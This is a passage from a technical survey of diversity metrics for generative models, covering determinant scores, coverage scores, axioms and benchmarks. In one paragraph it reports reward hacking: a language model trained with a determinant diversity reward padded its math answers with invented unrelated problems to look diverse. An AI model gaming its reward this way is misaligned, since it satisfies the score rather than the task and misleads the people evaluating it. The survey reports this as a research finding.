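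Chen and Ahmed then trained a plain network and PaDGAN on 38,802 cross-sections of aircraft wings. Quality was the ratio of lift to drag. During training, a neural network estimated this ratio. For the evaluation, Chen and Ahmed computed it with the simulation program XFOIL, so the quality figures don't depend on the estimates used to train PaDGAN. A design scored zero if its simulation failed. The mean diversity score was −12.5 ± 4.9 for PaDGAN and −22.0 ± 1.5 for the plain network. In every run, PaDGAN's samples were more diverse than the training data, while the plain network's samples were nearly always less diverse. Mean quality was 76 for PaDGAN and 56 for the plain network, but the intervals of ±44 and ±66 are so wide that this difference is only suggestive.

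### When two scores disagree

Regenwetter and colleagues trained an autoencoder and an adversarial network on six clusters of points and computed a range of scores for each. The autoencoder's output was more uniform, while the adversarial network's was more spread out. The determinant score responds to both properties, so comparing the two models' scores tested which property affected it more.

| Measure | Better if | Autoencoder | Adversarial network |
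|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the convex hull | higher | 5.651 | 7.173 |
| Average distance to the centre | higher | 1.120 | 1.391 |
| Determinant score | lower | 14.398 | 14.688 |
| Average distance from a real point to the nearest generated one | lower | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Average distance from a generated point to the nearest real one | lower | 0.043 | 0.018 |

The adversarial network scores clearly higher than the autoencoder on the convex hull measure. The hull depends only on the outermost points, so the samples that the autoencoder placed near the centre add nothing to it. The autoencoder scores 2% higher on the determinant measure.

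Regenwetter and colleagues warn that small differences in the determinant score may reflect sizeable differences in diversity. If their score is minus the average log-determinant, as its range and direction suggest, the gap of 0.29 means that the determinants of the autoencoder's subsets are typically about a third larger. But they report only one trained model of each kind. In Chen and Ahmed's test problems, even the most stable method had confidence intervals of ±0.4 or more for its mean over ten trainings. Chen and Ahmed used a different kernel and different data, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 0.29 could easily vanish or reverse after retraining. The 27% gap in the convex hull looks more reliable.

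The last two rows help to interpret the autoencoder's lead. Its samples came closer to the real points on average, so it covered the data better, but they also strayed further from the data. A user who looked only at the determinant score would not know that some of the autoencoder's diversity came from samples in regions with no data.

### Reference-based metrics that are coverage scores

The average distance from a real item to the nearest generated one is facility location in another form. Let *U* be the set of real items, *S* the generated set and *d*(*a*, *v*) the distance between a generated item *a* and a real item *v*. Choose a constant *c* at least as large as any of these distances, and define the similarity as *c* − *d*(*a*, *v*), which is never negative. The generated item with the smallest distance to *v* then has the highest similarity to it, so

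$$\sum_{v\in U}\max_{a\in S}\big(c-d(a,v)\big)=c\,|U|-\sum_{v\in U}\min_{a\in S}d(a,v).$$

The left side is the facility location function. Dividing by the number of real items shows that the average distance equals *c* minus the average similarity, so a lower distance always means a higher facility location score.

For example, suppose the real designs are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and *c* is 3. With samples at 0.2 and 2.9, the distances from the real designs to their nearest samples are 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The similarities, 3 minus each distance, add up to 10, and 3 − 10/4 is also 0.5. With samples at 0.2 and 0.4, the average distance is 1.25 and the similarities add up to 7.

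Since facility location is monotone, the average distance never rises as a generator produces more samples, so Regenwetter and colleagues ask for a standard sample size. The guarantee for greedy selection also applies, but to *c* minus the average distance. Suppose *c* is 1 and the best ten samples in a pool leave an average distance of 0.1. Greedy selection is then guaranteed to reach only 63% of 0.9, or 0.57, which allows an average distance of 0.43.

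The score that image researchers call Coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the distance with a yes-or-no question. Each real item gets a ball whose radius is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other real items. The score is the share of real items whose ball contains at least one generated item:

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{v\in U}\min\big(1,\,c_v(S)\big),$$

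where *c<sub>v</sub>*(*S*) is the number of generated items in the ball around *v*. This is a weighted set cover with one concept per real item, namely being close to that item, and a weight of 1/|*U*| for each. A new sample gains the share of balls that contain it and no earlier sample, and this share can only shrink as the set grows. In the example, with *k* = 1, all the balls have a radius of 1. The samples at 0.2 and 2.9 cover all four real designs, and those at 0.2 and 0.4 cover two.

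The argument holds because the radii come from the real data and stay fixed while the generated set changes. A common version of Recall draws the balls around the generated items, and because each radius depends on the other generated items, this version is not a set cover. Suppose the generated items are at 0 and 10, and *k* = 1. Both balls have a radius of 10, so a real item at −5 is covered. If the generator adds an item at 1, the ball around 0 shrinks to a radius of 1 and the real item at −5 is no longer covered. Adding a generated item can therefore lower the score.

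Even a perfect generator scores below 100% on Coverage. If real and generated items come from the same distribution in equal numbers, any neighbour of a real item is about equally likely to be real or generated. The item is uncovered only if its *k* nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability about 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. A perfect generator scores about 50% with *k* = 1 and 97% with *k* = 5. With ten generated items for every real one, it would score about 91% with *k* = 1.

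A generator that has memorised its training data also does perfectly on both scores, with an average distance of 0 and every ball covered. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a check for this called rediscovery, in which the evaluator withholds part of the data from training and measures the distance from each withheld item to the nearest generated one. In their example with six clusters, this distance was 0.093 for the autoencoder and 0.099 for the adversarial network, nearly the same as on the full data, so neither model seems to have relied on memorising the data.

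Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a newer score of this kind, the Image Retrieval Score. It uses each generated image as a query to search a collection of real images, then counts how many different real images the queries retrieve. If each query retrieves only the closest real image, the count is again a set cover, in which each generated image covers one concept.

The raw count needs interpretation because several queries often retrieve the same image. Dombrowski and colleagues model the ideal case as drawing from an urn with replacement. With 10,000 real images and 10,000 queries, each equally likely to retrieve any image, the expected number of different images retrieved is 6,321. If a generator can reach only half of the real images, and reaches those equally often, the expected number is 4,323. That is 68% of the ideal count, so the ratio of the counts overstates the generator's coverage,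 which is 50%. One has to estimate the number of reachable images from the count.

Real photographs would not match the urn model either, because some images lie in emptier regions than others and are retrieved by more queries. If real items are placed at random on a line, an equal number of queries from the same distribution retrieves about 56% of them, compared with 63% under the urn model. It is therefore safer to compare a generator with a second sample of real images than with the ideal. Dombrowski and colleagues report that no current model surpassed 77% of the diversity of the training data. An earlier version of their paper (2024) reports at most 50% for off-the-shelf models and compares this to a set of faces in which one gender is perfectly represented and the other is missing.

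### Matching the diversity of real data

Comparing generated samples with real data can also guide training. Elfeki, Couprie and colleagues (2019) argue in *GDPP* that maximising diversity, as PaDGAN later did, produces samples that lie far apart but may not resemble the variety of the real data. Their method instead penalises the difference between the similarity matrices of each generated batch and a real batch.

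The embeddings come from the adversarial network's discriminator, the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Just before classifying an image, the discriminator turns it into a list of numbers. Elfeki and colleagues scale these lists to length 1 and compute the two similarity matrices. The first part of the penalty adds up the absolute differences between corresponding eigenvalues. The second part falls as corresponding eigenvectors align, with more weight on those with large eigenvalues.

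The first part, GDPP's penalty on eigenvalues, differs from a determinant because it adds up the differences between the generated batch's eigenvalues and the real batch's. If the real batch is the two composting schemes from the food ideas, its eigenvalues are 1.61 and 0.39. A generated batch of two identical items has eigenvalues of 2 and 0, so its penalty is 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78. A generated batch of two unrelated items has eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so its penalty is 0.61 + 0.61 = 1.22. The unrelated items therefore get a larger penalty than the two copies, even though they have the highest possible determinant.

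The second part is harder to justify. The similarity matrix has one row per item in the batch, so each eigenvector has one entry per item. But the items are in random order, so there is no reason for the third real image to correspond to the third generated one. Elfeki and colleagues trained with each part separately and found that the second part still helped.

One test uses two artificial datasets with known clusters, eight in a ring and 25 in a square grid. It counts the clusters found among 2,500 samples from each trained model, which is a concept count, and measures the share of samples within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre. Both numbers are necessary because a model can produce samples close to a centre while missing most of the clusters. On the ring, 99.3% of a plain adversarial network's samples were close to a centre, but all of them belonged to one cluster.

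The grid gives the most useful evidence on maximising a determinant because Elfeki and colleagues also trained a version that did so. The figures are averages over several training runs.

| Training penalty | Clusters found in the ring (of 8) | Close to a centre | Clusters found in the grid (of 25) | Close to a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant alone | 8 | 82.9% | 12.6 | 21.7% |
| Eigenvalues only | 8 | 67.0% | 20.4 | 15.9% |
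| Eigenvectors only | 8 | 65.2% | 18.2 | 35.2% |
| Both parts (GDPP) | 8 | 71.7% | 24.8 | 68.5% |

On the ring, pushing the samples apart also moves them to the clusters, and training on the determinant worked very well. On the grid, the samples reached only half of the clusters, and most lay outside all of them. A model trained on the determinant can therefore still miss many of the kinds of item in its data.

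On images, Elfeki and colleagues again used measures that played no part in the training. Each image in their Stacked-MNIST dataset combines three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identified the digits in 26,000 generated images. The standard network produced 427 of the combinations, and the same network with GDPP produced all 1,000. Adding GDPP to a variational autoencoder raised the number from 341 to 623. Small photographs have no such list of possible kinds, so they searched for the generator's closest possible output to each of a set of real images. This is the distance version of facility location, with everything the generator could produce as the set. GDPP reduced the average error slightly, from 0.0911 to 0.0883, but the measure can be misleading because a blurry image may lie close to many real ones.

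Besides their concern that GDPP copies the biases of its data, Chen and Ahmed found that it did not work for data on different scales when they tried it on several test problems. It is not among the four models in their experiments, so they don't compare it directly with PaDGAN.

Regenwetter and colleagues come closest to measuring the drawbacks of maximising diversity. They trained three networks on about 4,000 bicycle frames, each with 37 dimensions. One was a plain network, and the other two used determinants weighted by structural performance, one of them with specific targets as well. The plain network covered the existing frames best. The other two produced frames that were far more diverse and performed better, many of them unlike any in the data. These networks would suit a designer looking for a better frame, but not someone who wanted a faithful picture of the bicycles people make.

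### Determinants as training rewards

After a model has trained on a score, a high value of that score is weak evidence of diversity, because training may have raised it in a way the designers didn't intend. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore advise checking with other measures whenever a score has served as an objective. Chen and Ahmed's diversity score isn't an independent check, because it uses the same kernel and bandwidth as the training penalty. As expected, the diversity-only model scored highest on it in all three artificial problems. Their overall score is more informative because none of the models trained on it directly, though PaDGAN and the quality-only model did learn from the same quality function.

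Several recent projects use determinants to train video and language models. The training rewards each answer separately, so they have to divide a group's score among its members. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* scores each attempt by dividing the determinant of the whole group by the determinant of the group without that attempt. This ratio is the squared height of the attempt above the space spanned by the others. In the group of *Compost It!*, kerbside pickup and the festival, each composting scheme gets 0.63 and the festival gets 1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues add the identity matrix before taking the determinants and use the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 0.60 to each composting scheme and 0.69 to the festival. If the two schemes were exact copies, each would still get 0.41.

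Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also report the clearest example of a model exploiting the score. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they first rewarded correct final answers together with the determinant. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated material, such as a multiple-choice question about powers of 5, which made the responses differ while the answer stayed correct. They then tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the prompt and the response, but the model solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and then invented one about walking Bobby's dog.

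Both scores that such training optimises would have looked fine, and some independent measures might have too, because added text on random subjects also increases the share of distinct word sequences, a common measure of variety. Someone had to read the responses to discover the problem. It disappeared when Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model, a neural network that judges the whole response.

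For their main results, they reported several measures not used in training. Some count distinct or overlapping word sequences among ten responses. Another is whether at least one of ten attempts solves the problem, which is a practical test of whether the variety is useful. On GSM8K, they compared their method with training on quality alone and with two other ways of encouraging diversity, one that favours unlikely correct answers and one that adds an entropy term.

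| Training | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Solved in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Bonus for unlikely answers | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| Determinant | 0.42 | 91.2% |
| Determinant with five times the weight | 0.62 | 93.3% |

Training with the bonus for unlikely answers produced by far the most varied wording but the fewest solved problems, so varied wording is a poor sign of varied solutions. The determinant did about as well as the entropy bonus on this task and better on general instructions, where responses averaged 5.92 in quality with the determinant, 5.65 with quality-only training and 4.71 with the entropy bonus.

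Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge diversity, and compared its scores with people's on 18 prompts. A score above 0.5 meant that the determinant-trained model's four answers were judged more diverse than the quality-only model's. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.67 and people's averaged 0.66. People judged the determinant-trained model more diverse on 17 prompts and were undecided on one. The correlation between the two sets of scores across the 18 prompts is only about 0.41, although the researchers describe them as highly correlated. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems fairly good at judging which model is more diverse overall, but its score on a single prompt seems to be a poor guide.

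Kazimi and colleagues use a determinant to diversify generated videos without training a video generator. They train a language model to turn a user's request, such as a dog playing on a beach, into several more detailed prompts, and an existing generator makes the videos. The reward for a new prompt is the amount it adds to log det(*I* + *L*) when added to a set of example prompts for the same request, plus a term for relevance to the request. The determinant measures only the diversity of the prompts, and the generator may not follow every detail in a prompt, such as a moving camera, so it makes sense that Kazimi and colleagues also measured diversity on the videos themselves.

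Kazimi and colleagues used the Vendi Score and two other entropy scores, Truncated CLIP Entropy and Truncated Inception Entropy, all computed from frames of the videos. They also scored how well the videos matched the request. The two truncated entropies and the matching score are not fully independent of the training, because to build the training data they had one language model propose prompts and a second judge them with these three measures. The Vendi Score was not used in that step. The table shows the results for the video generator Wan2.1.

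| Source of the prompts | Vendi Score | Truncated CLIP Entropy | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request, unchanged | 9.20 | 19.76 | 0.280 |
| Language model trained on the examples only | 11.05 | 14.05 | 0.251 |
| The same, then the relevance reward | 8.87 | 20.06 | 0.283 |
| The same, then the determinant reward | 11.72 | 27.05 | 0.255 |
| The same, then both rewards | 11.29 | 31.95 | 0.311 |

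By the Vendi Score, training on the examples accounts for most of the gain in diversity, and the two rewards together add only 0.24. By Truncated CLIP Entropy, training on the examples alone makes the videos much less diverse than using the unchanged requests, and adding the rewards more than doubles the score. The determinant reward increases diversity on both measures compared with the relevance reward alone, but its share of the overall gain depends on the measure.

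Kazimi and colleagues also ran a study with human raters. Participants saw sets of four videos for each of ten prompts, without knowing which method had made them, and rated each set from 1 to 5. The full method scored 4.07 for diversity and 4.28 for matching the prompt, compared with 3.10 and 3.80 for Wan2.1 with unchanged prompts. Ten prompts is a small sample, but this is the strongest evidence in the paper because the ratings depend on neither the determinant nor the measures used to select the training data.

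A determinant can also select answers from a model that has had no special training. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* draws a pool of answers and then uses a determinantal point process to choose a varied subset. On ordinary web text, its basic version raised the log-determinant from −8.2 to −6.3, while the quality score changed from −39.4 to −40.1. The higher log-determinant is weak evidence of diversity, because the method selects for that quantity. Ambrosia, a benchmark of ambiguous questions that lists the valid interpretations of each, provides a better test. The pools contained at most 42% of the interpretations on average, and the selected answers kept 52 to 53% of the interpretations in their pools. The selected answers therefore covered about 22% of the valid interpretations at best, and no subset of the pools could have covered more than 42%.

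## Tests against known differences in diversity

Nobody can count the distinct stories in a set the way a program counts digit combinations, so researchers test diversity scores indirectly. They build datasets with a known diversity ranking, check whether the score predicts how well a model trains on a dataset, check the score against axioms, or ask people to judge diversity.

### Datasets built in a known order

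Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench, a benchmark for 21 diversity scores that take embeddings as input. Each sequence in the benchmark has five datasets of 10,000 items, which differ in only one of variety, balance and disparity. In the variety sequences, the number of topics rises from 10 to 50. The balance sequences always have 50 topics, but the items range from evenly spread to very uneven, with half on one topic and another 30% on the next four. In the disparity sequences, the 50 topics come from 10 broad domains in the first dataset and 50 in the last. Su and colleagues order the five datasets by each score and compare that order with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is right, 0.9 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. They average the correlation over five versions of each sequence.

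Half of the benchmark consists of random points with 384 coordinates, scattered around topic centres, which are themselves scattered around domain centres. Six scores had correlations of at least 0.9 for all three properties on these points. They were the log-determinant, the Vendi Score, RKE, the average pairwise distance, DCScore and Graph Entropy. The other half consists of sentences from English Wikipedia, turned into embeddings of the same length. No score reached 0.9 for all three properties on these embeddings.

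| Score | Average correlation over the three properties, Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
| Average distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | 0.77 |
| Log-determinant | at most 0.75 |

The log-determinant's correlation for disparity fell from 1.00 on the simulated points to 0.24 on the Wikipedia sentences, so its average across disparity, variety and balance could be at most 0.75. A score that ordered the datasets at random would have an average correlation of around 0 over five sequences, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so 0.24 is hard to distinguish from chance.

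Su and colleagues suggest that noise in the text or properties of the embeddings may explain why nearly all scores did worse on Wikipedia. The log-determinant has another weakness, because it gives the same weight to a given proportional change in any eigenvalue, however small the eigenvalue is. If adding domains doubled ten of the 384 non-zero eigenvalues, the score would rise by 6.9, but a 2% fall in each of the other 374 would lower it by 7.6. In the simulated data, the points scatter in the same way around every topic centre, so the small eigenvalues hardly change from one dataset to the next. Real sentences about prisons scatter differently from those about tea, so swapping topics can shift all the eigenvalues at once.

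The known order is less certain for text. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. A sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics was filed under prisons, because Fisher invented a metal detector that prisons use. Wikipedia's domains are an imperfect guide to disparity, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are in different domains. But Graph Entropy had a correlation of 0.80 for disparity on the same sentences, so most of the order can be recovered from them.

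Graph Entropy did best overall, and Su and colleagues recommend it to users who have no particular property in mind. For each item, it divides the distances to all other items by their total and computes the entropy of these shares, then adds up the entropies of all items. Dividing by the total removes the scale of the distances, so ten unrelated stories, all at distance 1 from one another, get the same score (10 × log 9, or 22.0) as ten lightly reworded versions of one story, all at distance 0.01. This is a serious flaw for someone checking a generator for mode collapse, and the benchmark does not reveal it because none of its sequences shrinks all distances together.

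The ranking of scores also changes with the embedding. For disparity, the total length of the shortest network connecting all items had a correlation of 0.68, below Graph Entropy's 0.80. Averaged over three embedding models, however, network length had the higher correlation, 0.70 to 0.61. On the simulated points, when the embeddings had 2,048 entries, the log-determinant fell below 0.9 for at least one property or became unstable between runs. The Vendi Score, RKE, DCScore and Graph Entropy had neither problem at any of the five embedding lengths tested.

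No score responded to one property and ignored the other two, so a user cannot tell from a higher score whether the items cover more topics or spread more evenly over the same ones. The benchmark's 21 scores include no coverage score such as facility location, which would need a reference set. If the reference were all 50 topics, facility location would pass the variety test easily, because a set that draws on more of the topics is closer to the reference almost by construction. Ahmed and Fuge's experiment with points in 15 clusters had a similar design but compared only the determinant and the cluster reward.

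Yang and colleagues ran another test with a known order of diversity, and this one includes facility location. Besides the datasets with 100 distinct examples, they made datasets of 10,000 examples containing between one and 5,000 distinct examples, each repeated equally often. They drew the examples from a pool of about 396,000. The table shows some of the results. Facility location is divided by the size of the pool, so it is the average similarity between an example in the pool and its closest match in the dataset.

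| Distinct examples | Facility location, per pool example | Vendi Score, in millions | Average pairwise distance | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0 | −∞ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −∞ |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −∞ |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.99 | 0.63 | −∞ |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 9.92 | 0.63 | −∞ |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 16.1 | 0.63 | −13,800 |

Facility location and the Vendi Score rank all six datasets correctly. The average distance stops rising at about 100 distinct examples, and the log-determinant does not distinguish a dataset with one distinct example from one with 5,000. The Vendi Scores are useful only for ranking here, because they exceed 10,000, the maximum for a set of 10,000 items. The printed formula combines a base-2 logarithm with the natural exponential, but that would raise the maximum only to about 590,000, which is not enough to explain the reported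 scores.

Copies are an easy case because almost everyone agrees that they add no diversity. Yang and colleagues also tested a case where the correct ranking is a matter of opinion. They selected 20 of 150 points in a plane in three ways: mostly from two tight clusters, as far apart as possible, and spread out but with more points where the pool is dense. They consider the third the most diverse, but a designer looking for unusual ideas might well choose the second.

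### Predicting how well a model trains

Diverse training data should help a language model follow many kinds of instruction, so a good diversity score ought to predict how well a model does after training. Wang and colleagues tested their log determinant distance, which compares a dataset with random points on a sphere. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of nine collections of instructions and responses and measured how well it followed instructions. The correlation between distance and performance was −0.85. It is negative because a lower distance means a more diverse dataset.

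With only nine collections, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.43 and −0.97. The correlation also depended on how Wang and colleagues represented the examples. They tried embeddings from two language models and the weight gradient, which records how training on an example would change the model's weights. Only the weight gradient gave a useful prediction. Two examples have similar gradients if they would change the model's weights in the same direction. This similarity may matter a great deal for training, but it need not match what a reader would call similar.

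The collections differed in more than diversity. Those with responses from a stronger language model scored as more diverse, but a stronger model also writes better responses. Response length mattered even more. Wang and colleagues used several methods to select 10,000 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older model.

| Selection from Alpaca | Answers preferred by GPT-4 | Average length of an answer, in tokens |
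|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 90 |
| DPP on weight gradients | 26% | 104 |
| Longest responses | 39% | 152 |
| DPP combined with response length | 41% | 150 |

Selecting long responses without considering diversity more than doubled the win rate. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers, so part of the gain may come from the judge's bias. Any score that was higher for collections with long responses would have correlated with these results.

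Yang and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. Nearly all of their 53 datasets came from one pool, all had 10,000 examples, and no selection method used a quality score. Some methods chose examples far from one another, others chose examples that covered the pool, and others copied a few examples many times. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each dataset and combined its results on two tests of instruction following. They repeated the experiment with 25 datasets and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each diversity score, the table gives the average of its rank and Pearson correlations with these results.

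| Score | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D, another measure of vocabulary | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi Score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise Euclidean distances | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
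| Average spread per dimension | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Entropy over 1,000 clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The correlation reported for the log-determinant is not comparable with the others. Yang and colleagues call the score log determinant distance but compute it without a reference dataset. For LLaMA, 24 of the datasets contain copies and so have a log-determinant of −∞, which an ordinary correlation cannot include. Yang and colleagues must have either left these datasets out or replaced their scores with finite numbers, but they do not explain which.

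Facility location dropped from 0.77 to 0.08 because all examples are so alike in Qwen's embeddings that the average similarity between the pool and its closest matches lies between 0.86 and 0.90 for every dataset. The dataset of examples chosen to be far apart had the lowest score and produced the best model. A dataset of 1,000 random examples, each copied ten times, scored slightly higher than one of 10,000 distinct random examples. More distinct examples should cover the pool better, so Yang and colleagues probably computed the two scores somewhat differently.

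They conclude that each score favours datasets selected by its own criterion. In their LLaMA experiments, Bukharin and colleagues' method, which maximises facility location, scored highest on that measure, and selecting the farthest examples scored clearly lower. But both produced good models, with combined results of 1.25 and 1.31. The far-apart dataset even had a lower facility location score than a random selection from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot, whose result was only 0.83. The distance to the nearest neighbour has the opposite bias. On that measure, the far-apart dataset scored 0.86 and the facility location dataset 0.60, about the same as a random selection from the WizardLM collection (0.59), whose result was 0.72.

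Yang and colleagues' NovelSum score adds up the distances between examples, with more weight on close neighbours and on regions where the pool is dense. Its lead depends on its settings. Doubling the exponent on density lowers the correlation for LLaMA from 0.97 to 0.76, and removing the weight on close neighbours lowers it to 0.55. If they tuned the settings on these datasets, 0.97 is too high an estimate. The 0.90 for Qwen is better evidence because they kept the same settings.

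Yang and colleagues believe that, with their controls, training results directly reflect diversity. Su and colleagues disagree with this kind of inference because a score may predict training results by capturing something other than diversity. For example, Yang and colleagues gave NovelSum a density weight because dense regions, such as mathematics and code, contain a lot of useful detail. That is a reason to train on more mathematics, but it doesn't make a dataset full of mathematics more diverse.

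A score can also have a lower correlation because it measures diversity correctly. A dataset of random strings, for example, is extremely varied but would train a poor model, so a score that missed its variety would correlate better with model performance. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing a training dataset, but it doesn't establish whether the score measures diversity. It is even less relevant to a generator's output, which nobody intends to train on.

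### Axioms

Diversity scores can be tested mathematically, without data. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) propose three axioms for any score computed from the distances between a fixed number of items. Monotonicity requires the score to rise if some distances grow and none shrinks. Uniqueness requires it to rise if a copy is replaced with an item that differs from all the others. Continuity requires that a tiny change in the distances never makes the score jump. None of the 14 existing scores they checked satisfied all three axioms.

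| Score | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant | fails | fails | holds |
| Vendi Score | fails | fails | holds |
| RKE | holds | fails | holds |
| Average pairwise distance | holds | fails | holds |
| Smallest pairwise distance | fails | fails | holds |
| Share of distinct items | fails | holds | fails |
| Largest number of items that are all more than a set distance apart | fails | fails | fails |

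The determinant and the Vendi Score fail monotonicity because, as noted earlier, both can rise when two items become more alike. The determinant also fails uniqueness. If a set contains two pairs of copies, its determinant is 0, and it stays 0 when a new item replaces one of the copies, because the other pair remains.

RKE's failure is less obvious. Suppose the items are three arrows in a plane, at angles of 0, 1.1 and 1.5 radians. The middle arrow is close to the third and somewhat similar to the first. Replacing it with a copy of the third removes almost all of its similarity to the first, so RKE, as an effective number, rises from 1.76 to 1.79 even though only two different items remain.

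Some of these failures occur even with distances that real embeddings could produce, as Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*. They place two points at distance 1 from a third, then increase the distance between those two from 1.76 to 1.99. With an RBF kernel of bandwidth 1, the determinant falls from 0.375 to 0.347, and the Vendi Score falls too. In another test, two points are at 0 and two at 0.5 on a line, and one of the points at 0.5 moves to 0.25. The set gains a distinct item, but its average pairwise distance falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The Vendi Score and RKE also fall, and the determinant stays at 0.

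Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that satisfy all three axioms. For each subset size from two upward, the simpler one finds the largest product of pairwise distances within any subset of that size, then adds up these products. Designs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line score 3 + (1 × 2 × 3) = 9. If the middle design becomes a copy of the first, the product for all three is 0 and the score falls to 3. No known method finds the best subset of every size quickly for large sets, though Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest it may be possible for about 100 items.

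Ban and colleagues propose a score that is easier to compute, for items with coordinates. They put a hill of volume 1 over each item, highest at the item itself and sloping away in all directions, and measure the total volume under the hills, counting any overlap only once. For two items at distance *r*, the score is

$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}},$$

where σ sets the width of the hills. It is 1 for two copies and approaches 2 as the items move apart. With σ = 1, the two composting schemes from the food challenge score 1.40 and two unrelated ideas score 1.58.

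This is a coverage score. The surface at each point is as high as the nearest item's hill there, so the total volume is facility location with every point in the space as a reference item. The volume is submodular, and adding a copy of an item does not change it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova had left submodular functions out of their study, partly because some of these functions assume that one can list or sum over all possible items. Ban and colleagues avoid this problem because their volume depends only on the distances between the items in the set.

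For large sets, they estimate the volume by random sampling. By their formula, estimating the volume for 10,000 items to within 10% with 95% probability takes about 32 million checks of whether a random point lies under a given hill. The axioms hold for the exact volume but not for the estimate, which varies slightly from run to run.

The score still depends on the bandwidth σ, which can reverse the ranking of two sets. For items on a line, the score is 1 plus Δ/√(Δ² + 4σ²) for each gap Δ between neighbours. With σ = 1, the four evenly spaced designs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 2.34, and the two close pairs at 0, 0.1, 9.9 and 10 score 2.08. With σ = 10, the evenly spaced designs score 1.15 and the close pairs 1.45. Both rankings are consistent with the axioms, because some distances are larger in one set and some in the other.

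A more basic objection is that a measure satisfying the axioms cannot reward balance. Suppose a set has nine items, some of them copies of idea A and the rest copies of idea B, and someone adds a tenth. If the tenth item differs from both ideas, the uniqueness axiom requires a higher score than if it were a copy of B. This remains true as the item moves gradually towards A, so by continuity adding a copy of A must score at least as high as adding a copy of B. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that the two scores are equal. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove more generally that the score of a set with copies cannot depend on which items are copied.

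Under these axioms, a generator that gives one answer nine times and another once must score the same as one that gives each answer five times. The Vendi Score ranks the even split higher, and Stirling would count the difference as part of diversity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, and the axioms suit that meaning. A measure that fails the uniqueness axiom can be better for finding mode collapse, because the usual sign of mode collapse is that one answer takes up too large a share.

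### Agreement with human judgement

People's ratings are hard to collect, though they seem the natural test for stories or images. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for a set of ten texts and about 50 million for the 10,000 sentences in one EmbDivBench dataset. Su and colleagues add that ratings of diversity can depend on other things, such as how well written the texts are, so raters may score a set of clumsy but varied stories too low.

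Some researchers have asked people to produce differences in diversity instead of rating them. According to Su and colleagues, Tevet and Berant (2021) had crowd workers write sets of texts with higher or lower diversity, and also used sets that a model generated at different temperatures. Higher temperatures also produce more errors, so a score that reacts to errors would pass the temperature test without measuring the variety that readers notice.

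Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, report that their DCScore agrees better with human judgement than the existing scores they compared it with. DCScore treats each item as a class of its own and asks how reliably one could assign the item to its own class by similarity. For item *i*, the probability is

$$P_{ii}=\frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(K_{ij}/\tau)},$$

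and the score is the sum of these probabilities over all items. The parameter τ controls how sharply the score separates similar items.

With τ = 0.1, the two composting schemes score 1.96 and two unrelated ideas score 2.00. With τ = 1, they score 1.19 and 1.46. Zhu and colleagues describe the score as an effective number of items that ranges from 1 to the size of the set, but it approaches the upper end only when τ is small. Su and colleagues set τ to 1 in EmbDivBench, which would give 10,000 completely unrelated texts a score of only 2.72. The low scores do not affect the order of the datasets, but they cannot be read as counts. A score that agrees with people's judgments at one value of τ may also not agree with them at another.

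DCScore is an entropy-like score without eigenvalues, so its result does not apply to determinants or coverage scores. The human evidence for the determinant is mostly indirect. Raters found more variety in the output of a language model that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained with a determinant, and in videos that Kazimi and colleagues made with a determinant reward. Neither study had people rate sets across a range of determinants, which would be needed to tell whether a set with a determinant of 0.6 looks more diverse to them than one with 0.4.

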